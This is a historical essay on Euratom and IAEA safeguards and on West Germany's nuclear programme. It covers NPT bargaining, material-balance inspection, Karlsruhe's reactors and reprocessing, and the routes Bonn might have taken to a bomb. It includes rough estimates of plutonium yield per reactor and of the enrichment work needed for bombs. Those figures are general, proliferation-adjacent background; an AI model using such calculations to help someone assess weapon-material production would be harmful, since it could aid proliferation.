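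The exemption became more awkward as Washington began to rely on the IAEA elsewhere. *IAEA Safeguards* (Erlewine, 1962) reports that American and Euratom officials met in October 1962 to discuss changing the policy on whether other countries that received American material should accept IAEA safeguards.

### Bonn's demands on the treaty

The exemption had to change to fit a worldwide treaty. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT, under which states without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them and would accept safeguards to verify that promise. The Soviet government did not want NATO allies to certify one another. It was most worried about West Germany, and Euratom's inspectors were West Europeans.

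Matthias Küntzel, a political scientist who had worked for the Greens in the Bundestag, reconstructed the dispute from interviews with several dozen diplomats and officials. In *Bonn und die Bombe* (1992), he concludes that Bonn's stand on controls nearly wrecked the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. He believes no other non-nuclear government had as much influence on the treaty's wording.

Bonn's first concern was that foreign inspectors with free access to West German nuclear plants could learn industrial secrets. West German firms hoped to export reactors, and Karlsruhe, the main nuclear research centre, was developing a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more plutonium than it burns. West German industry had feared French inspectors in 1956, and Dulles reported the same fear about Soviet inspectors in 1958. By 1967 Bonn was defending Euratom's inspectorate, French nationals included,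 against the IAEA, so it had evidently come to accept French inspectors and considered the IAEA's worse.

The other complaint was unequal treatment. The NPT exempts nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that exploded a device before 1967, from compulsory safeguards. West German firms would have to open their plants to inspection while their American, British and French competitors did not. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson tried to meet this objection by offering to open American civil plants to the IAEA once the treaty's safeguards applied elsewhere, and Britain made a similar offer.

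If the IAEA took over inspections in Euratom's five non-nuclear members and stayed out of France, the common nuclear market would be split between two inspectorates. American negotiators at one stage proposed giving Euratom three years to reach an arrangement with the IAEA, after which the IAEA would step in automatically. West Germany and its partners rejected this deadline because the IAEA could have taken over simply by letting it pass.

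The final text of the NPT does not name Euratom. Article III requires each non-nuclear state to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, but allows states to conclude it "either individually or together with other States". Euratom's five non-nuclear members could therefore negotiate as a bloc. When they signed the NPT, they announced that the agreement must be one of verification and leave their rights and obligations under Euratom intact. On this reading, the IAEA would check Euratom's findings instead of starting from scratch.

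### Counting at strategic points

It was still unsettled what inspectors could see. Wolf Häfele, who led the fast breeder project at Karlsruhe, and his colleagues argued that inspectors did not need to move freely through a plant, because they could measure the flow of material with instruments at a few fixed points and treat everything in between as a closed box.

At a reprocessing plant, the natural points are the tank where the operators first dissolve the fuel, the outlet for the separated plutonium, the waste line and the store. The inspector then draws up a balance for a period:

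material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts empty and receives fuel containing 10 kilograms of plutonium. It ships 9.6 kilograms as product and 0.2 as waste, and 0.1 remains in the pipes, which leaves 0.1 kilograms unaccounted for. If the measurements are accurate to about one per cent, a gap of that size gives the inspector no reason for alarm, but a gap of 1.5 kilograms would. He can judge this without knowing the recipe for the chemical process, which the owner wants to hide.

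Checking the material balance at fixed points suited exporters, but it also had merit as a method of inspection. Inspectors would concentrate on the stages where weapon material exists and spend less time on natural uranium. The method's weakness is that a material balance cannot reveal an undeclared plant, and inspectors limited to fixed points are unlikely to find one.

The preamble of the NPT endorsed the principle. In 1971 the IAEA's governors built it into their model for agreements with all non-nuclear members of the treaty, so a proposal from Karlsruhe came to govern inspections well beyond West Germany. This supports Küntzel's claim about Bonn's influence. He thinks Bonn wanted to maximise its freedom to export and minimise the chance that anyone would detect a military use. He points to Iraq, an NPT member whose secret weapons programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, as proof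 that the approach had failed.

The Iraqi case shows that rules limiting inspectors' access could hide an importer's secret plant. It is weaker evidence of Bonn's intentions, because the same rules protected exporters' trade secrets, and West Germany had many of those. The older rules had not worked much better in practice. They gave inspectors wider access on paper, but only to the plants and materials that a state had placed under an agreement.

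### The verification agreement of 1973

The Council of Ministers gave the Commission its negotiating instructions on 20 December 1971, according to the American Society of International Law's *Agreement on Safeguards Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1973). France sat on the Council, so it had a say in safeguards that would not apply to it. On 5 April 1973 the IAEA, Euratom and seven non-nuclear member states (the original five, plus Denmark and Ireland) signed the agreement. It has 98 articles, and a protocol of 25 articles sets out how the two inspectorates work together.

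The Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973) gives the IAEA "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all material in peaceful nuclear activities. Euratom applies the safeguards, and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings. The IAEA must take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is, but it must also make independent measurements and observations.

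West German plants continued to report to the Commission, which passed the figures to the IAEA in Vienna. IAEA inspectors normally came at the same time as Euratom's and did much of their work by observing them. They could make their own checks where the detailed arrangements provided for it, or where they found it essential and urgent. On routine visits they could only go to the agreed strategic points and see the records. Euratom's inspectors kept their wider right of access, so they saw more of a plant than the IAEA inspectors who were checking their work.

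The IAEA's model rules, which the agreement followed, also capped routine inspection. A reactor could receive up to 50 inspector-days a year. For a reprocessing plant, the annual ceiling in inspector-days was 30 × √E, where E is the larger of its stock and its yearly throughput in effective kilograms, but never less than 450. The small plant in the earlier example, with 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, would have the minimum ceiling of 450 days. A plant separating a tonne a year would have a ceiling of about 950 days, and one separating four tonnes about 1,900. Between those two plants the inspection ceiling doubles, while the plutonium that could go missing within a one per cent measurement error quadruples, from 10 kilograms to 40.

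Several clauses address the fear of spying. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect industrial secrets. Euratom can keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises, where IAEA staff may read them. The IAEA also needs the consent of Euratom and the states for each inspector it sends. If Euratom's repeated refusals obstruct inspection, the IAEA's director general can take the matter to the Board of Governors. Bonn therefore did not have to admit a Soviet inspector, but it could not refuse every candidate.

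The largest change for West Germany was in what Euratom's inspectors had to check. Under the agreement's preamble, once the NPT was in force for these states, the Commission also had to satisfy itself that no material from peaceful activities went into nuclear weapons or other explosive devices. Article 77 of the Euratom treaty stayed the same, but it was no longer enough for material to be used as declared. If Bonn had declared its research plutonium for bombs after 1977, as in the 1962 example, the declaration would have been evidence of a breach, and the IAEA could have reported it to the United Nations Security Council. The agreement's safeguards lapse for a state that leaves the NPT, which the treaty permits on three months' notice, so they could give other countries warning but could not prevent a state from building a bomb.

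Bonn and its four partners held back ratification of the NPT until they had this verification agreement. Opponents fought the treaty in the Bundestag as late as 1974, and West Germany ratified it on 2 May 1975. The verification agreement came into force only on 21 February 1977, according to Euratom's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996). The IAEA therefore began regular verification of West German material almost seventeen years after Euratom set up its inspectorate.

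### Where France stood

France refused to join the NPT until 1992. Even as a member, it would not have had to accept IAEA safeguards, because it was a nuclear-weapon state. It still made an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, which came into force on 12 September 1981 and allows the IAEA to inspect civil material that France designates. These inspections cannot verify that France is not making nuclear weapons, because it makes them openly.

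| Material | Inspectors, 1960 to 1976 | Inspectors after the IAEA agreements |
|---|---|---|
| West German, of American origin | Euratom, with American checks on its system | Euratom and the IAEA |
| Other West German civil material | Euratom | Euratom and the IAEA |
| French civil material | Euratom | Euratom, and the IAEA where France allows it |
| French weapons material | Nobody | Nobody |

Because France was outside the 1973 agreement, its border with West Germany also mattered again for safeguards. Euratom still treated a West German shipment of plutonium to France as a transfer within the common market, but the IAEA treated it as an export and had a right to advance notice of large shipments. If West Germany had tried to get round its 1954 undertaking by sending plutonium to a French workshop, the IAEA would have learned of the shipment, though it could not have tracked the material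 inside the workshop.

Euratom inspectors applied the same rules in French civil plants as in West German ones, an advantage for West German industry that the IAEA could not offer. West German firms could not complain that their main continental competitor escaped inspection, except where the French work was military.

### Did Euratom weaken international control?

Cole's case is strongest for the years after 1958. The IAEA lost its best chance to gain experience in an advanced nuclear industry. Its claim to be impartial also suffered, because allies of the United States, its largest funder, had their own inspectorate.

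The IAEA had no working safeguards system in Euratom's early years. Its governors adopted their first safeguards rules only in 1961, and its inspectors made their first visit, to a Norwegian research reactor, in 1962. Skogmar notes that the IAEA had no practical role in controlling proliferation until more than a decade after its foundation. Before the NPT, it could inspect only what a supplier or a government had placed under its safeguards. Euratom covered all civil material in West Germany, including plutonium made from European uranium in European reactors. Without Euratom, that plutonium would probably have gone uninspected in the 1960s.

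Euratom's effect on the NPT is harder to judge. Bonn might have signed without Euratom, since its allies were pressing it to. But it had made the survival of Euratom's system a condition, four other governments did the same, and all five ratified after securing it. Euratom also let Bonn present inspection as cooperation with its neighbours instead of something imposed by the victors of 1945, which mattered to a government that had complained of discrimination for twenty years.

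Euratom reduced the IAEA's independence somewhat. The American government has acknowledged that, under the 1996 agreement with Euratom, the IAEA uses less inspection effort in the Community than in comparable plants where no regional system exists. Whether this is a sensible saving of effort or a loss of scrutiny depends on how far one trusts Euratom's inspectors. A conspiracy would now have to deceive a multinational staff and avoid detection by the IAEA's own measurements, which is harder than deceiving a national authority, though the IAEA takes fewer measurements than it otherwise would.

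The rule limiting inspectors' access to strategic points did more damage, but it resulted from Bonn's bargaining, not from Euratom's existence. It applied in every NPT member without nuclear weapons, and most of them had no regional inspectorate to make up for it.

Cole was right about the precedent. Japan, which had no equivalent of Euratom, delayed ratifying the NPT until 1976 and secured terms comparable to those of the Europeans. Brazil and Argentina, both then outside the NPT, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991. But this "Latinatom" did not keep the IAEA out, because the two governments and their new agency signed an agreement with the IAEA the same year that admitted its inspectors to all their nuclear plants.

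## What West Germany could build under Euratom, and what it tried

When the six founding members signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957, West Germany had no working reactor and no plant to separate plutonium or enrich uranium. By the end of 1971 it had several reactors, a small reprocessing plant and a share in a three-nation enrichment venture. Much of this work took place at Karlsruhe, where the federal government, the state of Baden-Württemberg and industry had founded a research centre in 1956.

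### The first reactor at Karlsruhe

The centre's first large project was Research Reactor 2 (FR2). According to *Beginnings* (2025), a short history by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), it was the first reactor of German design to sustain a chain reaction. It used natural uranium as fuel in a tank of heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction, so reactors that use ordinary water need enriched fuel. Heavy water is expensive but absorbs very few neutrons, so a country that buys it can run a reactor without an enrichment plant or foreign enriched uranium.

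Heisenberg had told the allies in 1954 that Germany wanted a reactor within about two years. FR2 took six years to build and started up in March 1961. Its operators then had to keep it at low power because its steel and aluminium tank was unfit for more, and the centre had to replace the tank (Eisermann 1966, *Der Betrieb des Forschungsreaktors FR 2*, a report from the operating department). FR2 reached its full heat output of 12 megawatts in December 1962. By then France's G1, which had more than three times the power, had been running for almost seven years.

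Scientists used FR2 to study neutron physics, test fuel and materials, and make radioactive preparations for medicine. It generated no electricity. The operators and experimenters agreed on a timetable a year ahead, normally with three weeks of running followed by a stop from Monday to Friday.

### How much plutonium FR2 could make

A natural-uranium reactor yields roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, which is the heat that one megawatt of power delivers in a day. This is a slightly more careful version of the rule of one gram used so far. Assuming that FR2 delivers 80 per cent of the heat it could deliver if it never stopped:

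12 MW × 365 days × 0.8 = 3,504 megawatt-days a year

3,504 megawatt-days × 0.9 g = 3,154 g, or about 3 kg of plutonium a year

The IAEA plans on 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb. FR2 would need about two and a half years to make that much, and a little under two years to make the 6 kilograms used in the Nagasaki bomb. One year's output would come close to the 3,500 grams of nuclear fuel that the allies had expected of the whole West German civil programme after 1954. However, Adenauer had offered to limit production for only five years, which had passed before FR2 reached full power.

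The yield of 0.9 grams agrees with the physics. To produce one megawatt-day, a reactor must split about 1.05 grams of uranium-235, and roughly another 0.2 grams absorb neutrons without splitting. In a heavy-water reactor, about 0.8 atoms of plutonium form for each atom of uranium-235 used up, or about one gram in total. Some of that plutonium splits before the fuel leaves the reactor, leaving about 0.9 grams.

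The load of 80 per cent is right for a good year. The timetable allowed 23 days of running in every 28, or 82 per cent, and breakdowns took about another 3 per cent. But FR2 reached this level only in 1965. Eisermann gives about 100 days of operation in 1963, 200 in 1964 and 210 in the first nine months of 1965. The first load of fuel, 6.8 tonnes of natural uranium, produced about 5,800 megawatt-days. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, it contained about 5.2 kilograms after almost three years, less than one bomb's worth by the IAEA's measure.

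This plutonium would have been of good quality for weapons. Weapon makers generally remove fuel after about 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne or less. FR2's first load averaged 850, and some rods reached 1,250. Uranium metal deforms under irradiation, which could explain the short exposure without a military motive. The operators had to discard 29 of the 203 fuel elements early, 14 of them because they had grown by more than 30 millimetres.

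If FR2 had kept burning natural uranium at the 1965 rate, its total plutonium output would have passed 8 kilograms in about the autumn of 1966. Instead, in October 1965, the operators replaced the first fuel load with uranium oxide enriched to 1.5 per cent, intending to raise the power to 44 megawatts. Enriched fuel yields less plutonium per megawatt-day, perhaps 0.6 grams, but at 44 megawatts and the same load factor that still makes nearly 8 kilograms a year, more than double the previous potential output. The change also made plutonium production depend on a foreign supplier, since West Germany could not enrich uranium itself. The fuel was almost certainly American, in which case Euratom had promised that nobody would use its plutonium for any military purpose.

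### The larger reactor

Builders started on the Multi-Purpose Research Reactor, known as MZFR, at Karlsruhe in December 1961. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives its heat output as 200 megawatts and dates its first chain reaction to 29 September 1965 and its final shutdown to 3 May 1984. It used heavy water and natural uranium, like FR2 at first, but it was a small power station with a gross output of 57 megawatts of electricity. The same calculation gives:

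200 MW × 365 days × 0.8 = 58,400 megawatt-days a year

58,400 megawatt-days × 0.9 g = 52,560 g, or about 53 kg of plutonium a year

That would be enough for more than six bombs a year, but both assumptions are too generous for MZFR. The European Nuclear Society puts its lifetime electricity output at 5 terawatt-hours. If it had run continuously after joining the grid in 1966, it would have produced about 9, so its average load was about 55 per cent. The real figure may be a little higher, because the reactor also heated the research centre's buildings. At 55 per cent, the estimate falls to about 36 kilograms.

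The yield also needs correcting for the long time fuel spends in a power reactor. To get as much heat as possible from each fuel element, the operator leaves it in until it has produced several thousand megawatt-days per tonne. During that time more of the plutonium splits, so the net yield drops to perhaps 0.6 grams per megawatt-day, and a larger share of what remains is plutonium-240. At that yield, MZFR made about 24 kilograms of plutonium a year.

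| Reactor and assumptions | Load | Yield (g per megawatt-day) | Plutonium per year | Bombs per year at 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR2 at 12 MW, a good year | 80% | 0.9 | 3.2 kg | 0.4 |
| FR2 at 12 MW, average from 1963 to October 1965 | 48% | 0.9 | 1.9 kg | 0.2 |
| MZFR, same assumptions as FR2 | 80% | 0.9 | 53 kg | 6.6 |
| MZFR, actual average load | 55% | 0.9 | 36 kg | 4.5 |
| MZFR, actual load and long exposure | 55% | 0.6 | 24 kg | 3 |

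The operators could have obtained better plutonium from MZFR by changing the fuel several times as often. This would have used several times as much uranium, and the extra shipments would have appeared in the monthly returns to the Euratom Commission.

Such estimates cover plutonium still inside used fuel, which nobody can use in a bomb until it is separated. They leave out the months the fuel must cool before reprocessing and the plutonium lost in dissolving, purifying and casting. They also omit the design work, the explosives and the aircraft or missile. For West Germany, the largest omission was a reprocessing plant, which the country did not have until 1971.

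### Separating the plutonium

France opened its reprocessing plant at Marcoule two years after its first reactor there, while the interval at Karlsruhe was ten years. The Karlsruhe Reprocessing Plant (WAK) processed more than 200 tonnes of fuel between 1971 and 1990, according to *Nuclear Engineering Expertise in Karlsruhe* (2019), a brochure by KTE, the company dismantling the site. Its builders meant WAK as a pilot for a commercial plant.

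Used fuel from power reactors of that period held roughly 5 kilograms of plutonium per tonne. If that figure applies to WAK's mixture of power-reactor and experimental fuel, the plant separated some 50 kilograms of plutonium a year and about a tonne over two decades, enough for more than a hundred bombs by the IAEA's measure. WAK was tiny by the standards of a civil industry, processing an average of about ten tonnes of fuel a year when a large power station discharges 20 to 30 tonnes.

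From 1971, West Germany could make plutonium and separate it on its own soil. Until IAEA verification began in 1977, Euratom's inspectors were the only international staff who regularly counted the plutonium at a working West German reprocessing plant. In those years, West Germany came closest to being like the imaginary research centre that lawfully holds enough plutonium for a bomb.

The developers abandoned the unfinished commercial plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria in 1989, after years of protest and rising costs, and WAK then closed as well. West German utilities had their fuel reprocessed mainly in France and Britain.

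### Enrichment and the choice of Almelo

Uranium enrichment offered another route to a bomb. West German engineers worked on two alternatives to the huge American gaseous diffusion plants. They developed one of these, the jet-nozzle process, at Karlsruhe. It blows uranium gas mixed with a light gas along a tightly curved wall. The heavier molecules press closer to the wall, and a sharp edge splits the stream. The process has few moving parts but uses a lot of electricity.

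The gas centrifuge proved more successful. It spins uranium gas in a tall, thin drum so that the heavier uranium-238 gathers near the wall. A plant passes the gas through thousands of centrifuges, using only a small fraction of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, continued the work in West Germany. In 1960 the American government, worried that small states might copy the machine, persuaded the West German and Dutch governments to make their research secret.

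Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to combine their centrifuge programmes. They built the first joint plants at Almelo and at Capenhurst in England. The treaty forbade the joint companies to make uranium for weapons. The partners did not open a centrifuge plant in West Germany until 1985, at Gronau, near the Dutch border.

Engineers measure an enrichment plant's capacity in separative work, which combines the amount of uranium with the degree of separation. Making 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in weapon-grade uranium takes a little over five tonnes of separative work. The pilot plants at Almelo had a capacity of some tens of tonnes a year. A 25-tonne plant, rearranged for the purpose, could make enough for four or five bombs a year. Fuelling one large power station takes about 100 tonnes of separative work a year, so a country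 that can supply its own power stations can also make many bombs, and can do so faster if it starts with fuel that is already slightly enriched.

Because the plant was at Almelo, in the Netherlands, Bonn would have had to seize foreign territory or win over the Dutch government to misuse it. But West German engineers kept their knowledge of the centrifuge, and nothing at Almelo would have stopped them from building another plant at home, though it would have taken years.

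Bonn also had a civil reason to want enrichment. In the early 1970s, political interference threatened the supply of American enriched uranium, which worried the West German nuclear industry, according to *Dennis Romberg*, Gray's 2021 review of Romberg's book on West German nuclear exports in the 1970s.

Romberg's book examines West German nuclear dealings with Brazil, Iran, Argentina, South Africa and the Soviet Union. Bonn wanted orders for Kraftwerk Union, the country's only reactor builder, especially after unemployment rose in 1975, and offered enrichment and reprocessing technology to win them. Brazil bought the jet-nozzle process. The West German company STEAG worked on enrichment with South African partners, and Romberg found that a South African attaché had acknowledged the jet-nozzle process's key role in his country's progress. In 1979, while Bonn was negotiating a second reactor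 for Argentina, West German and Swiss officials quietly undermined an agreement to demand inspection of all nuclear plants in buyer countries outside the NPT. Romberg concludes that West German nuclear policy in the 1970s had "no visible red lines".

Euratom did little to prevent these exports, because its inspectors tracked material within the Community and most of the risk lay in drawings, machines and training sold outside it. The exports prove that West Germany had mastered sensitive technology, but they are poor evidence that it wanted a bomb, because the motive Romberg documents is selling reactors. Officials also told themselves that buyers who got what they wanted would lose interest in weapons, a belief Gray calls patently unrealistic.

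### Did planners shape the programme for a bomb?

By the early 1970s West Germany was a threshold state, and two German historians argue that this was partly deliberate. In *Die Bombe als Option* (The Bomb as an Option, 2015), Tilmann Hanel argues that keeping a military option was one motive behind the country's nuclear infrastructure up to 1963, above all in the choice of heavy-water reactors. Stephan Geier's *Schwellenmacht* (Threshold Power, 2013) extends the argument to the governments from Adenauer to Helmut Schmidt and presents threshold status as a tool of secret diplomacy. Kollert's earlier *Atomtechnik als Instrument westdeutscher Nachkriegs-Außenpolitik* (2000) also covers the military and political use of "peaceful" nuclear technology.

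Geppert and Löttel count Hanel among the historians who think Adenauer secretly aimed at a sovereign atomic power. But a government can choose a reactor that would be useful for a bomb without having decided to build one. Documents that refute the claim about Adenauer's aim might therefore not rule out that his government wanted to keep the option open.

The reactors give the weaker claim some support. Natural uranium and heavy water suited a country that wanted plutonium free of American conditions. Sweden and Switzerland, which Hanel uses for comparison, both chose heavy-water reactors while they were considering a bomb. Strauss's private wish to keep the option open when he was atomic minister also supports the claim. Although nobody exercised the option, Schrafstetter writes that the mere possibility of a West German nuclear capability gave Bonn leverage with Moscow over German reunification.

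West Germany also had a civil reason to choose heavy water, which avoided dependence on American fuel. It would still have had to import most of its heavy water, and FR2 alone needed about 28 cubic metres. Canada, which had no weapons programme, built its whole power industry on heavy water and natural uranium, so a country's choice of reactor is weak evidence of its intentions.

The views of the physicists who built FR2 are evidence against a military purpose. In April 1957 eighteen physicists published the Göttingen Manifesto, opposing nuclear weapons for West Germany and refusing to take part in making or testing them. The signatories included Heisenberg and Karl Wirtz, who led the design of FR2. A minister who wanted a bomb from Karlsruhe would have had to change these men's minds or find other physicists, though the state could have hired others once it had the plutonium.

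The order in which West Germany built its plants is stronger evidence. A government that wanted a usable option in the 1960s needed a reprocessing plant soon after its first reactor, as France had, and a supply of plutonium free of foreign conditions. West Germany did not separate plutonium on a significant scale until 1971. In 1965 the centre switched FR2 to enriched uranium, which attached foreign conditions to most of the plutonium the reactor would ever make. MZFR still burned natural uranium, but its fuel stayed in the reactor too long for the plutonium to be ideal for weapons. West German utilities then chose reactors that used ordinary water and American-style enriched fuel, and the heavy-water power station at Niederaichbach in Bavaria ran only from 1972 to 1974.

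Hanel's cut-off of 1963 fits this evidence better than Geier's longer span. If the weapons option influenced the programme, it did so in the choice of FR2 and MZFR, and by the mid-1960s commercial considerations mattered more. Capability kept growing while the government gave the option less and less attention, so a historian who judges by capability alone will see the option getting stronger throughout.

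Andreas Lutsch is firmer about intentions. He concludes that Adenauer's government had no national nuclear ambition, according to Badalassi and Gloriant's summary of his chapter in their book, *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*. West German leaders, in this account, understood how dangerous a military project, alone or with France, would be without American approval. Another contributor, Benedikt Schoenborn, stresses that Willy Brandt, the chancellor whose government signed the NPT, believed the Nazi past obliged West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons and work for disarmament. Brandt's belief is hard to reconcile with Geier's single line of policy from Adenauer to Schmidt.

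Badalassi and Gloriant add that the alarm about West German ambitions began with Soviet propaganda and American officials of the 1960s, and that historians, mainly in the United States, carried it on after the Cold War. The suspicion could still be correct, and Adenauer gave some grounds for it. In January 1963 he told de Gaulle that Germany wanted no atomic bombs "unless developments in the world force it to", a remark that Geppert and Löttel quote as typical of his vagueness. That condition is close to what Hanel means by an option. But the defenders of the threshold thesis lack a planning document that connects it to a particular reactor or plant, with a date and a quantity of plutonium.

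### The agreements with France and Italy

Bonn's most definite step towards nuclear weapons was its cooperation with France and Italy, which had little to do with Karlsruhe. In November 1957 the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, Franz Josef Strauss and Paolo Emilio Taviani, agreed to develop arms together, including military uses of atomic energy. In April 1958 they agreed to finance an enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in southern France, with France and West Germany each paying 45 per cent and Italy 10 per cent. They left open who would control any warheads.

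De Gaulle returned to power on 1 June 1958. Within weeks he ended the atomic part of the cooperation because he wanted a purely French bomb, and France built the Pierrelatte enrichment plant alone.

The Euratom treaty came into force on 1 January 1958, between the two agreements, but it gave the Commission no power to stop them. The Commission could have commented on the plant as an investment project, but the defence exemption would have kept its inspectors away from any weapons work.

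The ministers did not use Euratom for the project either. According to Segers, the Armand draft that the West Germans rejected in 1955 included a joint enrichment plant for the Six. Less than three years later, Strauss was willing to pay almost half the cost of such a plant outside the Community. A Euratom plant would have served six governments under a Commission that Strauss distrusted, with inspectors on site, whereas the three defence ministers could keep their own plant secret and use it for weapons. The agreements also qualify Lutsch's view, since Strauss was prepared to explore a military project with France before he had American approval. But they did not last long enough to show whether the rest of the cabinet would have gone through with it.

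## Did Euratom close the routes to a German bomb?

Euratom was a serious obstacle to the secret diversion of civil material but did little to block the other three routes by which West Germany could have obtained nuclear weapons. Bonn could also have withdrawn openly from the 1954 undertaking and built a bomb at home, received weapons or a share in their control from an ally, or joined in producing them abroad. De Gaulle ended Bonn's nuclear cooperation with France and Italy in 1958, and the Euratom Commission played no part in that.

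### Secret diversion

Bonn could have built a secret bomb only with plutonium that its allies believed was in a civil plant. Euratom's inspectors counted the plutonium in civil plants, which the WEU's arms agency could not do.

Until 1971, however, West Germany had no plant that could separate a bomb's worth of plutonium in a reasonable time, so anyone who stole used fuel from Karlsruhe would have had no way to make a bomb from it. A hidden reprocessing plant would have taken years to build, and a West German programme without partners risked detection and censure abroad, according to Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018).

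The pilot plant at Karlsruhe removed that obstacle. It could separate roughly 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, or 8 kilograms in about two months. The Commission would learn by 15 April, from the plant's monthly return, of plutonium that left on 1 March. If the operator falsified the return, the loss could stay hidden until an inspector next weighed the store. This gave little warning, but no other body offered more until the IAEA began its own checks in 1977. Even the American ban on military use of American fuel depended on Euratom's inspectors.

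Euratom was therefore the main restraint on secret diversion for about six years, but in those years West German leaders were least likely to attempt it. Willy Brandt's government had already signed the NPT in November 1969, and nobody has shown that it or its successor wanted a bomb.

### Open withdrawal

If Bonn had renounced its promise and declared its plutonium for defence, the safeguards chapter would not have stopped it. But the other governments would have known from Euratom's accounts how much plutonium the country held, and so roughly how long they had to respond. Bonn would have had more to fear from their response than from any Euratom penalty.

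The legal ties were fairly loose. The WEU treaty ran only until 1998, as Skogmar points out. When Kennedy asked Adenauer in November 1961 whether he still stood by the promise, the chancellor said yes, but only as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". The Americans took this condition seriously enough to study it. In a 1962 report described by Lanoszka, they could not confirm that Dulles had ever endorsed the doctrine of changed circumstances, and they called its standing in international law dubious.

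West Germany's military position was a much stronger restraint than Euratom. Soviet conventional forces outmatched NATO's, and West Germany relied on American troops to ensure that an attack would bring in the United States. If it had announced a weapons programme in 1962, it would have had no usable bomb for some years, during which the Soviet Union would have had a strong reason to attack. Byun's *Stuck Onshore* (2024) argues that Western Europe did not become an independent counterweight to Moscow chiefly because of this vulnerability to preventive attack, rather than a lack of resources or a preference for cheap American protection. Byun's argument is about military strength in general, but it applies even better to a bomb, which gives no protection until it is finished.

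West Germany never tried to withdraw, so nobody can prove which restraint would have taken effect first. The best guess is its dependence on the United States, because a chancellor would have had to consider the American troops stationed there before announcing a withdrawal.

### Production with an ally

Adenauer was fairly open about joint production. At a press conference in February 1957, the month the Six settled who would own Euratom's plutonium, he mentioned the possibility of making nuclear weapons with France on French territory. Neither the 1954 undertaking nor the Euratom treaty forbade such production. French refusal blocked this route in June 1958.

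The Americans continued to worry about French and German cooperation on nuclear weapons. A telegram of December 1961 warned that France would very likely give the Germans technical nuclear information if the two countries went on pooling their scientific resources. In the summer of 1962 the State Department investigated with British help and found "no concrete evidence" of cooperation on weapons. However, the American ambassador in Bonn reported that the British thought it prudent to assume that French and German scientists were cooperating on weapons theory. The inquiries went on until at least December. Euratom's inspectors could have told the Americans little, because they had no access to the French workshops where such cooperation would have produced a weapon.

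### Weapons from an ally

West Germany came closest to nuclear weapons through NATO. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed that the United States was becoming vulnerable, and West Germans began to doubt that it would risk its own cities to defend them. A NATO plan, MC-70, provided for the European allies' forces to have tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use against an attacking army). In March 1958 the West German parliament, the Bundestag, agreed to equip the armed forces, the Bundeswehr, with missiles that could carry such weapons.

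Under the "dual-key" system, West German troops controlled the missiles and the Americans kept the warheads. The Americans would hand over a warhead only if both governments decided to fire, so Bonn could not fire one alone. Schrafstetter reports that Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told his foreign secretary he was content with this so long as "the key of the cupboard" was in American hands.

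Gerd Schmückle, Strauss's spokesman at the defence ministry, remembered the missiles as a substitute for a European deterrent with the French. He told the American television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, made by WGBH, that the European plan was "finished" when de Gaulle came to power, so Bonn went along with the Americans. But the Bundestag voted more than two months before de Gaulle returned to office, so Bonn was pursuing both options in the spring of 1958.

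Dual-key weapons were too short in range to counter the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. In December 1960 the Eisenhower administration proposed a Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet armed with ballistic missiles that the participating allies would own jointly and man with mixed crews. The missiles could be fired only if all of these allies agreed. Kennedy took up the plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, he told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that one reason for it was to make it harder for the Germans to press for nuclear weapons of their own.

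The Soviet government saw the fleet as a loophole for a German nuclear force and refused to sign a non-proliferation agreement unless the Americans gave up the plan. Britain and France also disliked the MLF, and in December 1964 President Johnson decided to let it lapse quietly. West Germany later got a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allied ministers discuss nuclear policy. *The Persistent Legacy*, a working paper on the country's place in the nuclear order, says West Germany gained some say in NATO's nuclear affairs, but German control of the weapons was out of the question.

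Euratom played no part in this. The warheads came from American military plants, stayed in American custody and never entered the Commission's accounts.

| Route | What Euratom would have done | Other restraints | What blocked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret diversion of civil material | Detected losses and punished firms | American conditions on American fuel, IAEA checks from 1977 | Lack of a reprocessing plant until 1971, then Euratom's inspectors |
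| Open withdrawal and a bomb at home | Shown other governments how much plutonium Bonn had, perhaps delayed supply | Need for American troops, fear of Soviet attack, NPT from 1975 | Probably the need for American troops |
| Joint production abroad | Nothing | French refusal, NPT from 1975 | French refusal in June 1958 |
| Weapons or control from an ally | Nothing | American custody, NATO's unanimity rule, NPT from 1975 | American custody |

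### Did American pressure decide the matter?

Scholars rarely start with Euratom when they ask why West Germany never built a bomb. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues from West Germany's record between 1954 and 1969 that a security guarantee may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking the bomb, and that the stronger state may also have to threaten to abandon that ally.

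Miller (2016) explains in *Article Review 50* that an ally in a dangerous place can never be sure its protector will stay, so it wants both the protection and a bomb. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave unless the ally gives up the bomb, and promise to stay if it does. The threat works better the more the ally depends on its protector's forces, and few states depended on American troops more than West Germany did.

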